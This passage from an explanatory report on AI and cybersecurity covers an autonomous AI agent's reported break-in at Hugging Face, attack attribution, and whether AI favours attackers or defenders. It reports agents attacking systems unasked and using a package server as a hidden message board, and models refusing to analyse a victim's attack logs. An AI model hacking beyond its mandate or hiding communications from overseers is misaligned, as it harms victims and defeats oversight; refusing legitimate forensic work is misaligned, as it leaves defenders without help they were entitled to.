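Schneier worries most about an AI that hacks a system without being asked, because "we might never know it happened". The Hugging Face case is partly reassuring. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *OpenAI’s Models Autonomously Hacked a Tech Startup*, Hugging Face said on 16 July that its attacker was probably an autonomous AI agent, five days before OpenAI publicly confirmed it. Hugging Face, which has unusual expertise in AI, could recognise an agent from its behaviour but could not identify whose it was.

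OpenAI took longer to recognise the attack, although it had the agents' own records. OhmyNews reports that the agents had begun using the package server as a message board around May.

Safety measures can also hinder investigators. Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro wrote in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that several leading models refused to analyse the victim's logs of the attack, because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack. The victim's team had to use an open-weight model instead, but a hospital without AI specialists might have given up after the first refusal.

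People can also suspect AI in incidents that didn't involve it. Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) mentions a cyberattack on JPMorgan Chase in mid-November but notes that nobody had confirmed AI was involved. According to 72news.ru, some of that month's outages came from organisations trying to strengthen their systems.

Experts who agree that an attack was autonomous may still disagree about whether it was the first. Jones credits the security company Sysdig with documenting the first fully agentic ransomware attack just over a week before the Hugging Face break-in. Google still recognised no such attack in September.

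A blind test could show how reliable these judgements are. Investigators would receive logs from attacks by people, ordinary scripts and AI agents, and try to tell which was which.

### Whether defenders gain as much

James Shank, Expel's director of threat operations, said that language models "advantage defenders more than attackers". Defenders already know their own networks and can inspect every system, while an intruder has to learn the network without being caught. He said the models would favour attackers only if defenders failed to use them. Nikesh Arora, the head of Palo Alto Networks, takes the opposite view, arguing that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to be right every time.

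Defenders are finding more vulnerabilities. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. A Microsoft tool took an average of 22 minutes and $3.60 to check each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel. At that price, checking 129,000 flaws would cost about $464,000, which is a small sum for the companies involved.

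Fixing flaws is much slower. Jones reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. Claranet cites an average of 60 to 65 days to fix a critical flaw, a figure that has barely changed. Manthorpe reported that Horne told Sky News in April that the time available for critical patches was "coming down to minutes".

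The PHP flaws of October 2026 show why finding a flaw first may not be enough to prevent attacks. Researchers found them with help from AI models, including OpenAI's, and privately told PHP's maintainers in August, who spent two months preparing a fix with their partners. Amazon still detected someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before their public disclosure, and attackers broke into systems in several countries within days of it. A security academic at Vanderbilt University called the outcome "luck, not a system" in Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*.

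Keeping a flaw secret while developers repair it is also becoming harder. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that someone accidentally released a video of the PHP attack before the patch was ready, which gave others enough information to reconstruct it with AI. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a developer whose agents found an exploit after he gave them only a rough idea of the flaw.

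The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Schneier has expected since 2018 that attackers would gain first and defenders later. In 2025, Adkins and colleagues suggested four stages towards stronger defence:

1. More people can search for flaws.
2. Companies run that search as a routine operation.
3. Development tools find and repair flaws before release.
4. Organisations patch other companies' software themselves, without waiting for the vendor.

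They called these stages speculation and gave no dates. The last stage would shorten the delay that helps attackers most, but it would not settle who pays when a home-made patch breaks a hospital's software.

To tell whether AI is helping attackers or defenders more, researchers could measure the time between the first working exploit for each serious flaw and the day when most affected systems have the fix. If AI helps defenders more, that time should shrink, even while the number of known flaws keeps rising.
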